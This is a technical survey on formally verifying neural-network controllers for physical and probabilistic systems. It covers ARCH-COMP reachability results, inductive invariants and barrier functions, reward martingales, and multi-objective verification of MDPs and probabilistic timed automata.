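ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verification tools, has a category for plants controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compares five tools on 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmarks and hardware for four of those tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax). The fifth, NNV, did not take part in 2026.

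The networks are small, with at most five hidden layers and fewer than about a thousand neurons. The table gives some of the 2026 times in seconds for three of the tools:

| Claim | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car keeps a safe distance for 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| A cart with a rotating arm stays within limits for 20 s | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| A double pendulum stays within limits for 1 s | unsettled | 67 | 825 |
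| A quadrotor reaches its target height within 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | unsettled |
| A robot avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal in 6 s, standard training | 412 | 135 | unsettled |
| The same robot task, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| A spacecraft keeps to its speed limit for 40 s | unsettled | no result | unsettled |

Some benchmarks have several variants, which makes 23 tasks. Tools proved the claim in 14 tasks and refuted it in 7. The spacecraft and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, were neither proved nor refuted. Sasaki and colleagues describe the set of solved tasks as essentially unchanged since 2025. The clearest progress was in speed. JuliaReach took 40 minutes on the double pendulum in Manzanas Lopez and colleagues' results, and about 14 minutes a year later.

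The robot results show that the training method can greatly affect verification. The robustly trained controller learned from whole sets of states rather than individual points. CORA verified it about 180 times as fast as it verified the standard controller. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 25 parts for the robust controller and 640 for the standard one.

Long horizons and large initial sets remain difficult. CartPole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 500 decisions in a 10-second run. CORA verified it only with each side of the initial box reduced to 40 per cent of its length, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the volume. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach needed initial ranges 100 times narrower than the benchmark specifies. For the spacecraft, simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but CORA could not prove it because the reachable set grew too large. Sasaki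 and colleagues attribute that benchmark's difficulty to its nonlinear safety limit, which ties the permitted speed to the distance from the target.

Some of the 14 proofs also cover less than the original benchmark. In the aircraft collision-avoidance tasks, a pilot can often choose among three accelerations each second, and the claim should hold for every choice over ten seconds. The tools instead followed a fixed rule, such as always choosing the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. A collision under either rule refutes the full claim, but avoiding one does not prove it, because there may be up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of choices. Even bringing the aircraft closest together at each step may miss the worst sequence, since the network's later advice depends on where the aircraft are.

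The result can also depend on how a tool models the controller. Immrax models the network as updating its output continuously, whereas the other tools hold each output constant until the next decision. In the single-pendulum benchmark, Immrax found a violation of the claim that the other three tools proved.

None of the 12 benchmarks limits an accumulated reward or cost. Their claims concern positions, angles, speeds and distances, even though reinforcement learning produced the spacecraft controller and the standard robot controller. The organisers could add such a limit by giving a plant one more differential equation. For the spacecraft, with thrusts u₁ and u₂, the equation ṙ = u₁² + u₂² would make r the total control effort. Tools that handle nonlinear plants could process this equation, but their bounds on r would have to stay tight over 40 decisions.

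## Certificates for safety and reward over an unlimited horizon

A *certificate* is a set of states, or a function of states, that must meet conditions on single steps of the system. Checking that it meets them proves a claim about runs of any length. This avoids the growing errors that limit reachability tools to short horizons, because it doesn't require computing where the system goes. The hard part is finding a certificate and checking its conditions at every relevant state.

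### Inductive invariants

An *inductive invariant* for a safety claim is a set I of states that meets three conditions:

- every initial state is in I;
- if a state is in I, so is every state that the closed loop can reach from it in one step;
- I contains no unsafe state.

The state is therefore in I at step 0, so it is also in I at step 1 and, by induction, at every later step. For a physical plant, "one step" must include the states between two consecutive decisions.

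Suppose a tank's level is x centimetres from its target. Each minute a controller halves the deviation, and an unpredictable flow then changes the level by up to 1 centimetre. The tank starts within 1 centimetre of the target, and deviations above 3 are unsafe. The deviation can reach 1.5 after one minute, 1.75 after two, and so on. An exact reachability tool would keep computing larger sets without finishing. But the set |x| ≤ 2 is an inductive invariant, because from any state in it the next deviation is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2.

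If a neural network N chooses the correction instead, the second condition requires |x − N(x)| ≤ 1 whenever |x| ≤ 2. A step-wise verifier can check this because it involves only one evaluation of the network. With the invariant, this one-step property is enough to guarantee safety forever.

This is consistent with the undecidability of reachability, because for any form of invariant that an algorithm can check, some safe closed loops have no invariant of that form. Suppose every safe loop had one. We could then run two searches in parallel, one simulating the loop to find an unsafe state and the other trying every candidate invariant in turn. One of them would always succeed, so we could decide reachability for the neural loops that simulate two-counter machines, which no algorithm can do.

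A failed search for an invariant therefore does not prove that the system is unsafe. The tank is safe, but an engineer who tried only |x| ≤ 1 and |x| ≤ 1.5 would find no invariant.

### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* B assigns a number to each state, and the states where B is at most 0 form an invariant. B must be at most 0 at every initial state and positive at every unsafe state, and if it is at most 0 now, it must be at most 0 after the next step. For the tank, B(x) = |x| − 2 works. If the state follows a differential equation, a common sufficient condition is that B never increases along any trajectory. We can check this without solving the equation by computing the derivative of B along the trajectories.

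That condition is stricter than necessary. The earlier tank, which fills according to ẋ = 1 − x, starts empty and never reaches 1 metre, although this cannot be proved with any positive tolerance δ without a time limit. The set x < 1 is an inductive invariant, because 1 − x shrinks exponentially without reaching 0. But no continuous barrier function satisfies the derivative condition, because it would have to be at most 0 at x = 0, never increase as the level approached 1, and still be positive at 1.

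### From a proved envelope to a question about the network

Control theorists have already found invariants for many systems by hand. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reuses proofs based on such invariants for neural controllers. *Differential dynamic logic* is a logic for programs that mix computation with differential equations. In it, [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every execution of the program α.

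The method starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that allows a range of actions in each state. An engineer proves a statement of the form

φ → [(envelope; plant)*] ψ,

where the star means any number of repetitions. If φ holds at the start, the safety condition ψ holds however long the system runs, whichever allowed actions the controller picks.

In their cruise-control example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap, v its rate of change (negative when the gap is closing) and b the strongest braking. The invariant is

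p > 0 and 2bp ≥ v².

Stopping the approach takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the invariant ensures that full braking can still prevent a collision. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows the car to hold its speed for a control period T if 2b(p + Tv) > v², which leaves enough room to brake afterwards, and it has a similar condition for other accelerations. With b = 100 and T = 0.1, a car closing at speed 20 needs a gap of 2 to brake and covers another 2 in one control period, so it may hold its speed only if the gap exceeds 4.

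The remaining step is to check whether the invariant contains a state where the network chooses an action outside the envelope. This check concerns the network alone and involves no differential equation or time horizon. If there is no such state, the closed loop is safe forever. The proof is again by induction, since the network chooses only actions that the envelope allows, and the envelope's proof shows that every such action preserves the invariant.

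This question is decidable if polynomial inequalities describe the invariant and the envelope, and the network is piecewise polynomial, as ReLU networks are. It can then be written as a formula about addition and multiplication of real numbers. The safety theorem also covers sigmoid networks, but their exponentials make decidability depend on Schanuel's conjecture again.

Safety itself remains undecidable. A network that leaves the envelope in some state may still be safe, because the closed loop may never reach that state or the envelope may be stricter than safety requires.

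Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints, so Teuber and colleagues developed Mosaic, an algorithm that handles polynomial ones. It encloses each polynomial constraint between linear ones, divides the inputs into non-overlapping regions, and passes each region to a linear verifier. When the verifier reports a violation, Mosaic finds the surrounding region in which the network is a single linear function and checks the original polynomials there, which eliminates false alarms. For piecewise-linear networks with bounded inputs and outputs, Mosaic always gives the correct answer.

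### Cars, aircraft and an airship

For cruise control, Teuber and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 64 ReLU neurons. About 3 per cent of its inputs led to unsafe actions, some of which caused crashes. They retrained it twice, starting about 13 per cent of the runs in the regions where it had failed. Mosaic then took 124 seconds to prove the new network safe for trips of any length, except in a small region with gaps below 0.08, where a backup controller can brake.

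Four reachability tools from the 2022 ARCH competition were also tried on 0.009 per cent of the states. One took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, and the other three reached no conclusion. These tools had to analyse the car's motion as well as the network, whereas the envelope's proof already covered the motion.

The aircraft networks advise pilots how to avoid collisions, and each has 270 ReLU neurons. There is one network for each previous piece of advice. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight of them for encounters with an aircraft in level flight, leaving out advice that the way is clear:

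| Previous advice | Result | Hours | Regions with unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Six kinds of advice to climb or descend at a given speed | all unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 each | 5,259 to 49,428 each |

In one failure, the network's advice is first to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more, then to descend at that rate, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. The "do not climb" proof needed Mosaic's exact check, because linear approximations alone produced false alarms. If the other aircraft is also climbing or descending, even the two safe networks can give unsafe advice.

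In the third study, an airship had to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. The trained controller flew 30,000 test steps without a crash. Verification then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, and in 4.1 hours it listed 72 regions with concrete violations. The failures required particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occurred in the random wind used for testing.

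### Reward martingales

Certificates can also bound expected reward. *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies controllers that read the state through noisy sensors. The noise is random, the plant is deterministic, and a run ends when it reaches a terminal state.

Let h be a function that gives each state a number, roughly an estimate of the reward still to come. For a non-terminal state s, define

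pre(s) = expected reward in the next step + expected value of h after that step.

The function h must lie between two constants K and K′ at all terminal states. It is an *upper reward supermartingale* if pre(s) ≤ h(s) at every non-terminal state, and a *lower reward submartingale* if pre(s) ≥ h(s) at every non-terminal state. For a run that starts at s₀, these conditions give

- expected total reward ≤ h(s₀) − K for an upper reward supermartingale;
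- expected total reward ≥ h(s₀) − K′ for a lower reward submartingale.

To prove the upper bound, let Yₙ be the reward earned in the first n steps plus the value of h at the current state. The condition on h means Yₙ never rises on average. Its expected value at the end of the run is therefore at most its starting value, h(s₀). Since h is at least K at the end, the expected reward is at most h(s₀) − K. The lower bound has the same proof with the inequalities reversed.

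Runs end at random times, so this argument relies on the *optional stopping theorem*, which requires the expected length of a run to be finite and the change in Y at each step to be bounded. The bound can fail when the expected length is infinite, as it is for a gambler who wins or loses 1 on each toss of a fair coin and stops when 1 ahead. The function h = 0 meets both martingale conditions, which would make the expected winnings 0, but the gambler finishes 1 ahead with probability 1.

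### A random walk

Consider a walk on the whole numbers that steps down with probability 0.7 and up with probability 0.3. It pays 1 for each step and stops at 0. With h(x) = 2.5x,

pre(x) = 1 + 0.7 × 2.5(x − 1) + 0.3 × 2.5(x + 1) = 2.5x.

The condition holds with equality, so h is both an upper and a lower certificate. Since h(0) = 0, the expected cost from x = 8 is exactly 2.5 × 8 = 20. The optional stopping theorem applies because h changes by 2.5 at each step and the walk has finite expected length, since it moves down by 0.4 a step on average.

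Training usually produces approximate candidates, which still give valid bounds if the inequality holds at every state. For h(x) = 3x, pre(x) is 3x − 0.2, which proves that the expected cost is at most 24. For h(x) = 2x, pre(x) is 2x + 0.2, which proves that the expected cost is at least 16.

### Measured bounds and a faulty tail bound

Zhi and colleagues trained neural networks as certificates for four control tasks, including CartPole and Mountain Car, with uniform or Gaussian noise in the sensors. For each initial state, they compared the certified bounds with the average reward in 200 simulated runs, and they report that the bounds enclosed the averages tightly. Training and checking one certificate took 22 to 38 minutes for CartPole, which has four state variables, and 9 to 20 minutes for a task with two.

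An expected cost of 20 does not rule out an occasional cost of 100. Zhi and colleagues therefore also give *tail bounds*, which limit the probability of a total reward far from its average. For a threshold c above the certified upper bound, their bound has the form

P(reward ≥ c) ≤ α + β exp(−γc²),

where α, β and γ are positive constants. The proof chooses a number of steps n that runs rarely exceed. It then applies *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far a sum of bounded random changes can stray from its average.

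However, the constants in the published proof are wrong. The proof treats the change in Y over the whole run as a single step, so n is missing from the exponent. For the walk from x = 8, the published constants give an upper bound of about 0.0003 on the probability of a cost of 30 or more, but a direct calculation gives a probability of 0.16. Restoring n gives a valid bound of the same form, but its value here is about 0.93. Markov's inequality, which requires only the expected cost and nonnegative costs, gives a tighter bound of 20/30, or about 0.67. Zhi and colleagues report that their tail bounds agreed with simulations, but the published constants can't serve as a guarantee because they fail for this walk.

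### Checking a learned certificate

Training can make a candidate satisfy its conditions at millions of sampled states and still leave violations between them. Zhi and colleagues handle this with a grid. Suppose every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, and let L_h, L_f and L_π be limits on how steeply the certificate, the plant and the controller can change. If the inequality holds at every grid point with at least

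τ × L_h × (1 + L_f(1 + L_π))

to spare, it holds everywhere. With τ = 0.02, L_h = 2 and the other two limits equal to 1, the required margin is 0.12. To bound the expected value of h, the check divides the possible noise into cells and uses interval arithmetic on each. If the check fails, the states that violate the condition join the training data, the grid becomes finer and training resumes.

This check can give looser bounds than the theorem because it uses the highest possible reward at every step for the upper bound and the lowest for the lower bound. The two certified bounds therefore differ by at least the range of rewards per step times the expected number of steps. This has no effect if the reward is 1 at every step. But if rewards vary between 0 and 1 and a run lasts 100 steps on average, the bounds are at least 100 apart. Using the range of rewards near each grid point would tighten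 them.

A fixed controller may have no certificate that a tool can find. Some researchers therefore train the controller and the certificate together, so that the certificate's conditions also guide the controller. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, do this for plants with continuous random disturbances. Their certificate V is

- at least 0 everywhere;
- at most 1 at the initial states;
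- at least β at the unsafe states;
- decreasing on average everywhere outside the goal and the unsafe states.

The system then reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/β, so β = 20 guarantees at least 95 per cent. Kong and colleagues divide the state space into cells and, in each cell, compute interval bounds on V and its average rate of change. The training objective is the total violation of the four conditions, calculated from these bounds. If this total reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere and no separate verification is needed.

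The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so this method only works for systems with up to five. For a certificate in ten or more dimensions, Kong and colleagues check random samples instead. This shows with high confidence that the conditions hold outside a small region. But a run may pass through that region, so the result is weaker than a proof that covers every run.

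Other recent work reduces the work of checking by changing what the certificate has to cover. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) trains a policy together with a generalised Lyapunov function, which proves that the system settles at a target. The function may rise temporarily, which makes it easier to find, but the certified set is then no longer guaranteed to be invariant, so a run could leave it and enter an unsafe state before settling. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that checks a certificate during operation, but only on the region where it predicts the system will go next, so a successful check does not verify the certificate on the rest of the state space.

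In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (October 2026), Clement, Pierro and colleagues used a probabilistic search to find states where a learned certificate wrongly predicted safety, then used those states to improve the certificate. They report no safety violations in autonomous racing experiments when the certificate restricted the controller's actions. This evidence is experimental, and a probabilistic search can miss violations.

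Reinforcement learning already produces a *value function* V(s), the expected discounted reward from state s. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that this function can encode a certificate. Suppose a policy earns 1 at each step in a goal state and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor γ, and needs at most H steps on average to reach the goal from any state. Then 1/(1 − γ) − V(s) falls on average by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) at each step outside the goal, which proves that the policy reaches the goal infinitely often with probability 1.

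The theorem assumes that the policy already has this property and that V is exact. With γ = 0.9 and H = 20, the guaranteed fall is only about 0.014, while V can be as high as 10, so small errors in a learned value function could make the check fail. Abate and colleagues tested the idea on finite grid worlds, where they could compute V by solving equations. According to Marzari and colleagues, learned certificates move the work of verification elsewhere but do not remove it.

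### Combining safety and reward certificates

Two separate proofs are enough for a conjunctive claim, such as that a controller is safe and its expected reward is at least 50. An inductive invariant can prove that every run is safe, and a lower reward submartingale can prove the bound on expected reward. Both proofs must cover the same controller and the same disturbances. A safety proof that assumes sensor errors of at most 0.2 cannot be combined with a reward proof for Gaussian noise, because such noise can exceed any fixed limit.

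The safety proof can make the reward proof easier. Since no run leaves the invariant, the reward conditions only need to hold inside it. This does not work if the certificate guarantees safety only with high probability, because the few runs that leave the safe set also contribute to the expected reward.

The random walk shows how to combine a probabilistic safety certificate with a cost certificate. Suppose positions of 20 or more are unsafe. The function V(x) = (7/3)^(x−8) stays the same on average at each step, because 0.7 × 3/7 + 0.3 × 7/3 = 1. It equals 1 at the starting position x = 8 and about 26,000 at x = 20, so the probability that the walk ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 26,000. The cost certificate h(x) = 2.5x proves that the same walk costs 20 on average.

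These certificates do not show how safety, cost and reward vary together within a run. Suppose a safe controller has two equally likely runs, one that costs 10 and earns a reward of 2, and another that costs 30 and earns 6. A second safe controller has the same costs but the rewards swapped. Both have an expected cost of 20 and an expected reward of 4, so the same bounds hold for both. But only the first controller satisfies the trade-off claim that no run costs more than 25 while earning less than 4.

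To prove a trade-off claim, an engineer can add the running totals to the state and look for an invariant that relates them. For the original pump, the weighted sum of energy and output used earlier gives the invariant

energy = 2 × output − x

where x is the time since the job began. At x = 4 it proves the earlier claim that no run uses more than 6 units of energy while yielding less than 5 units of output.

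## Safety probability and expected reward in probabilistic models

An algorithm can compute which combinations of safety probability and expected reward a controller can achieve in a Markov decision process (MDP) with finitely many states and actions. This remains possible for many systems with clocks, but a cost limit on each run can make the problem undecidable. For neural networks that take continuous states as input, existing tools compute bounds on the probability of failure.

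### Mixing two strategies

Suppose strategy A keeps a system safe with probability 0.99 and earns 8 on average, while strategy B keeps it safe with probability 0.90 and earns 12. If the required safety probability is 0.95, only A qualifies. But a controller can also choose between them at random before it starts. If it chooses A with probability 5/9 and B with probability 4/9, the results are

safety: 5/9 × 0.99 + 4/9 × 0.90 = 0.95

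reward: 5/9 × 8 + 4/9 × 12 = 88/9, or about 9.78.

Other weights give the other points on the line segment between (0.99, 8) and (0.90, 12). Random choice therefore makes the set of achievable points convex, which is the main reason expected values are easier to handle than totals within a single run.

The figure of 0.95 is an average over the random choice. Once the controller has chosen B, the risk of an accident is 10 per cent. If every job must be at least 95 per cent safe under the strategy chosen for it, the mixture fails and only A is acceptable.

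### A linear program over visit counts

An MDP usually has too many strategies to list. With 50 states and 3 actions in each, there are 3⁵⁰ (about 7 × 10²³) ways to assign one action to each state. Etessami and colleagues avoid listing them by using a linear program, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints. Their method handles several probabilities at once. *Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011) extends it to expected rewards.

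The unknowns are visit counts. Let y(s, a) be the expected number of times that a run visits state s and the controller then takes action a. Suppose every run ends in a final state, either "finished safely" or "accident". For every other state s, the expected number of departures must equal the expected number of arrivals, counting the start of the run as an arrival:

Σₐ y(s, a) = start(s) + Σ P(s | s′, a′) × y(s′, a′),

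where start(s) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for the others, P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ leads from s′ to s, and the second sum covers all non-final states s′ and their actions a′.

The expected reward is the sum, over all states s and actions a, of y(s, a) times the reward for taking a in s, where y(s, a) is the expected number of times the controller takes a in s. The probability of finishing safely is the expected number of arrivals in the safe final state, because a run arrives there at most once. Both are linear in y, so maximising the expected reward while keeping the safety probability at least 0.95 is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time.

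The solution also provides a strategy, which takes action a in state s with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of the counts for all actions in s. This strategy ignores history, and Etessami and colleagues prove that using history would not help to reach final states with higher probabilities. If it did, some strategy with memory would achieve a point outside the convex set that memoryless strategies achieve. For some non-negative weights, this point would then have a higher weighted sum than every point in the set. That is impossible, because a weighted sum is a single objective and some strategy without memory or randomness is always optimal for it.

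### Why randomness and memory can be necessary

In an example from Forejt and colleagues, a machine has to complete two jobs. A fast attempt takes 1 time unit and 20 units of energy but fails with probability 0.1, in which case the machine has to try again. A slow attempt takes 3 time units and 10 units of energy and always succeeds.

Let F and S be the expected numbers of fast and slow attempts over both jobs. The balance equations add up to 0.9F + S = 2, because the machine completes two jobs. The expected energy use is 20F + 10S = 20 + 11F, and the expected time is F + 3S = 6 − 1.7F. If the expected energy use must be at most 30, F is at most 10/11, so the shortest expected time is 49/11, or about 4.45. One way to achieve this is to choose a fast attempt with probability 5/6 on each try at the first job and do the second job slowly.

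Without randomness, the shortest expected time would be 6 time units. Slow attempts never fail, so a deterministic strategy either never makes a fast attempt or is certain to make at least one. If it makes one, F is at least 1 and the expected energy use is at least 31. The formulas also give the whole trade-off curve, a line segment from 20 units of energy and 6 time units to about 44.4 units of energy and 2.2 time units.

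Some objectives also require memory. In a simplified version of an example from Etessami and colleagues, a robot can stay at station 1 or move permanently to station 2. It must have some chance of staying at station 1 forever and some chance of moving. A deterministic strategy rules out one of these outcomes. A memoryless strategy that leaves with a fixed positive probability at each step will eventually leave with probability 1. The robot meets the requirement if it tosses a coin once and remembers the result.

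To find such strategies, the algorithm adds to the MDP a finite automaton that records the relevant history, then solves the problem as before. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP but, for requirements written in temporal logic, doubly exponential in their length. The same bound applies when there is only one requirement.

Total rewards can also be infinite. Suppose one action leads to a state that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. A strategy that takes this action with probability one in a million has infinite expected reward, so it meets any reward target even though it almost never does anything useful. Forejt and colleagues therefore require that any reward the query maximises or bounds from below stay finite under every strategy that meets the probability limits. Their algorithm checks this before building the linear program.

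### Computing the curve and comparing controllers

The exact trade-off curve consists of finitely many flat pieces, but their number can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with n states whose curve for two objectives has at least n^(c log n) corners, for some constant c > 0. However, an algorithm can approximate the curve in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε. It finds a set of achievable points such that, for every achievable point, some point in the set matches or beats it when multiplied by 1 + ε.

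For a learned controller in a finite MDP, we can therefore use linear programming to check whether another strategy dominates it, meaning that the other strategy is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. We first solve linear equations to compute the controller's probability p of staying safe and its expected reward r. One linear program then finds the highest expected reward with safety probability at least p, and another finds the highest safety probability with expected reward at least r. No strategy dominates the controller exactly when these maximum values are r and p, respectively. In timed games, by contrast, it can be impossible to determine whether a controller is near-optimal, even when its cost is trivial.

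The comparison includes strategies that choose at random. The mixture of A and B, which has a reward of 9.78, dominates a deterministic controller with a safety probability of 0.95 and a reward of 9. If random choices were not allowed and A and B were the only alternatives, neither would dominate this controller. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), the tool Storm can restrict its multi-objective analysis to strategies with no randomness and limited memory. PRISM computes Pareto curves for combinations of total rewards and temporal-logic requirements.

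*Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (2020) reports that an approach using single-objective algorithms was clearly faster than linear programming on problems with long-run averages.

The same methods can prove that no strategy has a bad combination of expected values. In the machine example, every strategy that makes at most 0.5 slow attempts on average takes at most 19/6 time units on average, since the expected time is (2 − S)/0.9 + 3S, where S is the expected number of slow attempts. If another component guarantees that it requests at most 0.5 slow attempts on average, the time limit follows without analysing that component and the machine together.

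Forejt and colleagues used this approach on a randomised protocol by which three processes reach agreement. One version had almost 30 million states, and analysis of the whole model ran out of memory. Checking the components separately took 642 seconds and proved that the expected number of steps is at most 4,533. These bounds can be loose. For a smaller version, the method gave a bound of 260 steps, while the true maximum was 212.

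### Adding clocks

A *probabilistic timed automaton* is a timed automaton in which each edge has a probability distribution over its outcomes. An outcome consists of the next location and the clocks to reset. The controller chooses the delay and the edge, and the outcome is then sampled from that edge's distribution.

*Performance Analysis of Probabilistic Timed Automata using Digital Clocks* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a device that sends a message after exactly 2 time units. The message arrives with probability 0.99. Otherwise the device waits between 4 and 8 time units and tries again. The expected number of retries is 1/99, so the expected delivery time is between 2 + 4/99 and 2 + 8/99, or about 2.04 to 2.08 time units.

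Their method lets time pass only in whole units, and stops counting each clock at one more than the largest constant in its guards. The result is a finite MDP. They prove that it has the same highest and lowest reachability probabilities and expected costs as the original automaton, under these conditions:

- guards and invariants compare clocks with whole numbers and never with each other;
- all comparisons use ≤, ≥ or =, and none use < or >;
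- costs are non-negative.

For a fixed ε between 0 and 1, the proof rounds each time in a run down if its fractional part is at most ε and up otherwise. If two times differ by at most a whole number c, so do the rounded times, and the same is true of "at least c". The rounded run can therefore take the same edges with the same probabilities. The second condition matters because a guard such as 1 < x < 2 allows x = 1.5 but no whole number.

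Rounding can change the cost of a run, but the changes cancel out on average. If every value of ε is equally likely, a time of 1.3 becomes 2 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, which averages 1.3. Costs are linear in these times, so the cost of the original strategy is an average of the costs of whole-number strategies, and at least one of those is at least as good as the original.

Assuming that all expected costs are finite, we can deduce from the rounding method that the argument also works for several objectives. The probabilities and expected costs of any real-time strategy are an average of those of whole-number strategies, and a controller can achieve that average by choosing among the whole-number strategies at random. The finite MDP therefore has the same trade-off curve as the real-time model for reachability probabilities and expected costs.

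The number of states grows exponentially with the number of clocks. With two clocks and constants up to 1,000, each location can have about a million combinations of clock values. Making the time unit ten times as long reduces this to about 10,000. If the new constants are not whole numbers, an engineer can round upper limits up and lower limits down. The results are then bounds on the true probabilities and costs.

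### A cost limit on every successful run

Whole-number clock values no longer suffice for computing how likely a run is to reach its goal within a budget. In the earlier pump game, the job uses 6 + 2t units of energy if demand is low and 20 − 2t if it is high, where t is the time of the switch in hours. Suppose demand is now equally likely to be low or high, and the pump must switch before the demand is known. With a budget of 13, switching at 3.5 hours succeeds with probability 1. Switching at 3 or 4 hours succeeds with probability 1/2, and no other whole-number time does better.

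Berendsen, Chen and Jansen (2009), in *Undecidability of Cost-Bounded Reachability in Priced Probabilistic Timed Automata*, prove that no algorithm can solve this problem in general. The question is whether some strategy reaches a goal with probability at least p at a cost of at most κ. It is undecidable for automata with

- three clocks and cost rates of 0 and 1;
- two clocks and whole-number cost rates, which may be negative;
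- three clocks and positive whole-number cost rates.

The proof simulates a two-counter machine. If the counters hold a and b, one clock reads x = 2⁻ᵃ3⁻ᵇ and another reads y = 0. To add 1 to the first counter, the strategy has to halve the stored value, so it waits for a time d, after which the clocks read x + d and d. An edge then has three equally likely outcomes. One continues the simulation with d as the new stored value, and the other two test whether d = x/2.

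If X and Y are the clock values at the time of the test, one test ends the run at a cost of 8 + X − 3Y and the other at 8 + 3Y − X. The budget is 8, so both tests succeed only if X = 3Y, which requires a delay of d = x/2. For example, if x = 1, the correct delay is 0.5. A delay of 0.6 gives X = 1.6 and Y = 0.6, so the second test costs 8.2 and exceeds the budget.

If the machine never halts, the strategy can simulate it perfectly, so with probability 1 the run eventually enters a test and reaches the goal within budget. If the machine halts, a perfect simulation has some chance of reaching STOP instead of the goal, and an imperfect one has some chance of failing a test. The goal is therefore reachable within budget with probability 1 exactly when the machine does not halt. To extend the reduction to a threshold p below 1, an extra random step at the start sends the run to STOP with probability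 1 − p.

In the version with positive cost rates, every run that reaches the goal takes exactly 9 time units, so a deadline does not make the problem decidable, although it does for ordinary timed automata with costs and rewards. Limiting the number of edges in a run would make it decidable, because there would be finitely many possible sequences of random outcomes, and linear inequalities describe the delays that keep each sequence within budget. The problem is also decidable if the controller can act only at whole-number times and the cost rates are non-negative whole numbers, because the remaining budget can then be part of a finite MDP's state. Both decidability claims are deductions from the definitions.

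The proof depends on the difference between a probability of exactly 1 and a probability slightly below 1. If ten additions in a row lead to STOP, a perfect simulation reaches STOP with probability 1 in 59,049. Berendsen and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can decide if the probability can be strictly greater than p. An earlier algorithm, in *Probably on Time and within Budget* (Berendsen, Jansen and Katoen, 2006), answers that question correctly when it halts, but it may run forever. *Fortuna* (Berendsen, Jansen and Vaandrager) describes the first tool for checking such automata.

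### Replacing a neural controller with probability intervals

Fixing a learned controller's choices in a finite MDP leaves a Markov chain, a model with only random transitions. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) takes this approach for policies that choose actions at random. A controller that reads positions and speeds has infinitely many possible states, so tools group them into finitely many *abstract states*.

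*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) builds an ordinary MDP from these groups of states for controllers that face random faults or sensor noise. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) covers controllers that choose their actions randomly. A neural network gives each action a score, and the controller chooses an action with probability proportional to e raised to its score. These probabilities can vary a lot within a group of states, so the 2022 method uses an *interval MDP*, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities.

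The method starts with a polyhedron that contains the initial states and repeats these steps up to the horizon:

1. Find the highest and lowest score of each action over the polyhedron. For ReLU networks, a solver can do this with linear constraints and whole-number variables that record which neurons are active.
2. Convert the scores to probabilities. If one action scores between 1 and 2 and the only other action scores between 0 and 1, the first has a probability between 0.5 and 0.88.
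3. If any of these ranges is wider than a threshold φ, split the polyhedron and return to step 1. The tool samples 1,000 states to find a good place to split.
4. For each action, compute a polyhedron that contains all possible next states.

The tool then finds the highest probability of failure that the interval MDP allows. The real controller's probability of failure cannot be higher.

Suppose an analysis shows that a controller stays safe with a probability between 0.93 and 0.98. The controller meets a requirement of 0.92 and fails a requirement of 0.99. Whether it meets a requirement of 0.95 is unknown, because the true probability could be 0.94 or 0.96. A finer abstraction may settle this.

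Bacci and Parker's method gives only the lower end of such a range. It can show that a controller fails with probability at most 0.07, and so is safe with probability at least 0.93, but it cannot prove that a controller violates a requirement. This is partly because it counts an abstract state as a failure if any state in it is unsafe. A lower bound on the probability of failure would have to count only abstract states that are entirely unsafe, and use the choices and probabilities that make failure least likely.

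### Bacci and Parker's experiments

Bacci and Parker tested the 2022 method on three tasks: keeping a ball bouncing with a paddle, driving without hitting the car ahead, and keeping a pole upright. The networks had two hidden layers, with 32 neurons per layer for the ball task and 64 for the others. The table gives some of the results. "Merging" means that the tool reuses an earlier abstract state if it contains the new one, which makes the model smaller but less precise. Unlike a rectangle, an octagon can have diagonal sides.

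| Task | Steps | φ | Abstract states | Highest failure probability | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, wide range of starting speeds | 20 | 0.1 | rectangles, merging | 0.63 | 30 |
| Same | 20 | 0.1 | rectangles, no merging | 0.006 | 91 |
| Same | 20 | 0.1 | octagons, merging | 0 | 33 |
| Car | 7 | 0.5 | rectangles, merging | 0.62 | 29 |
| Same | 7 | 0.33 | rectangles, merging | 0.084 | 85 |
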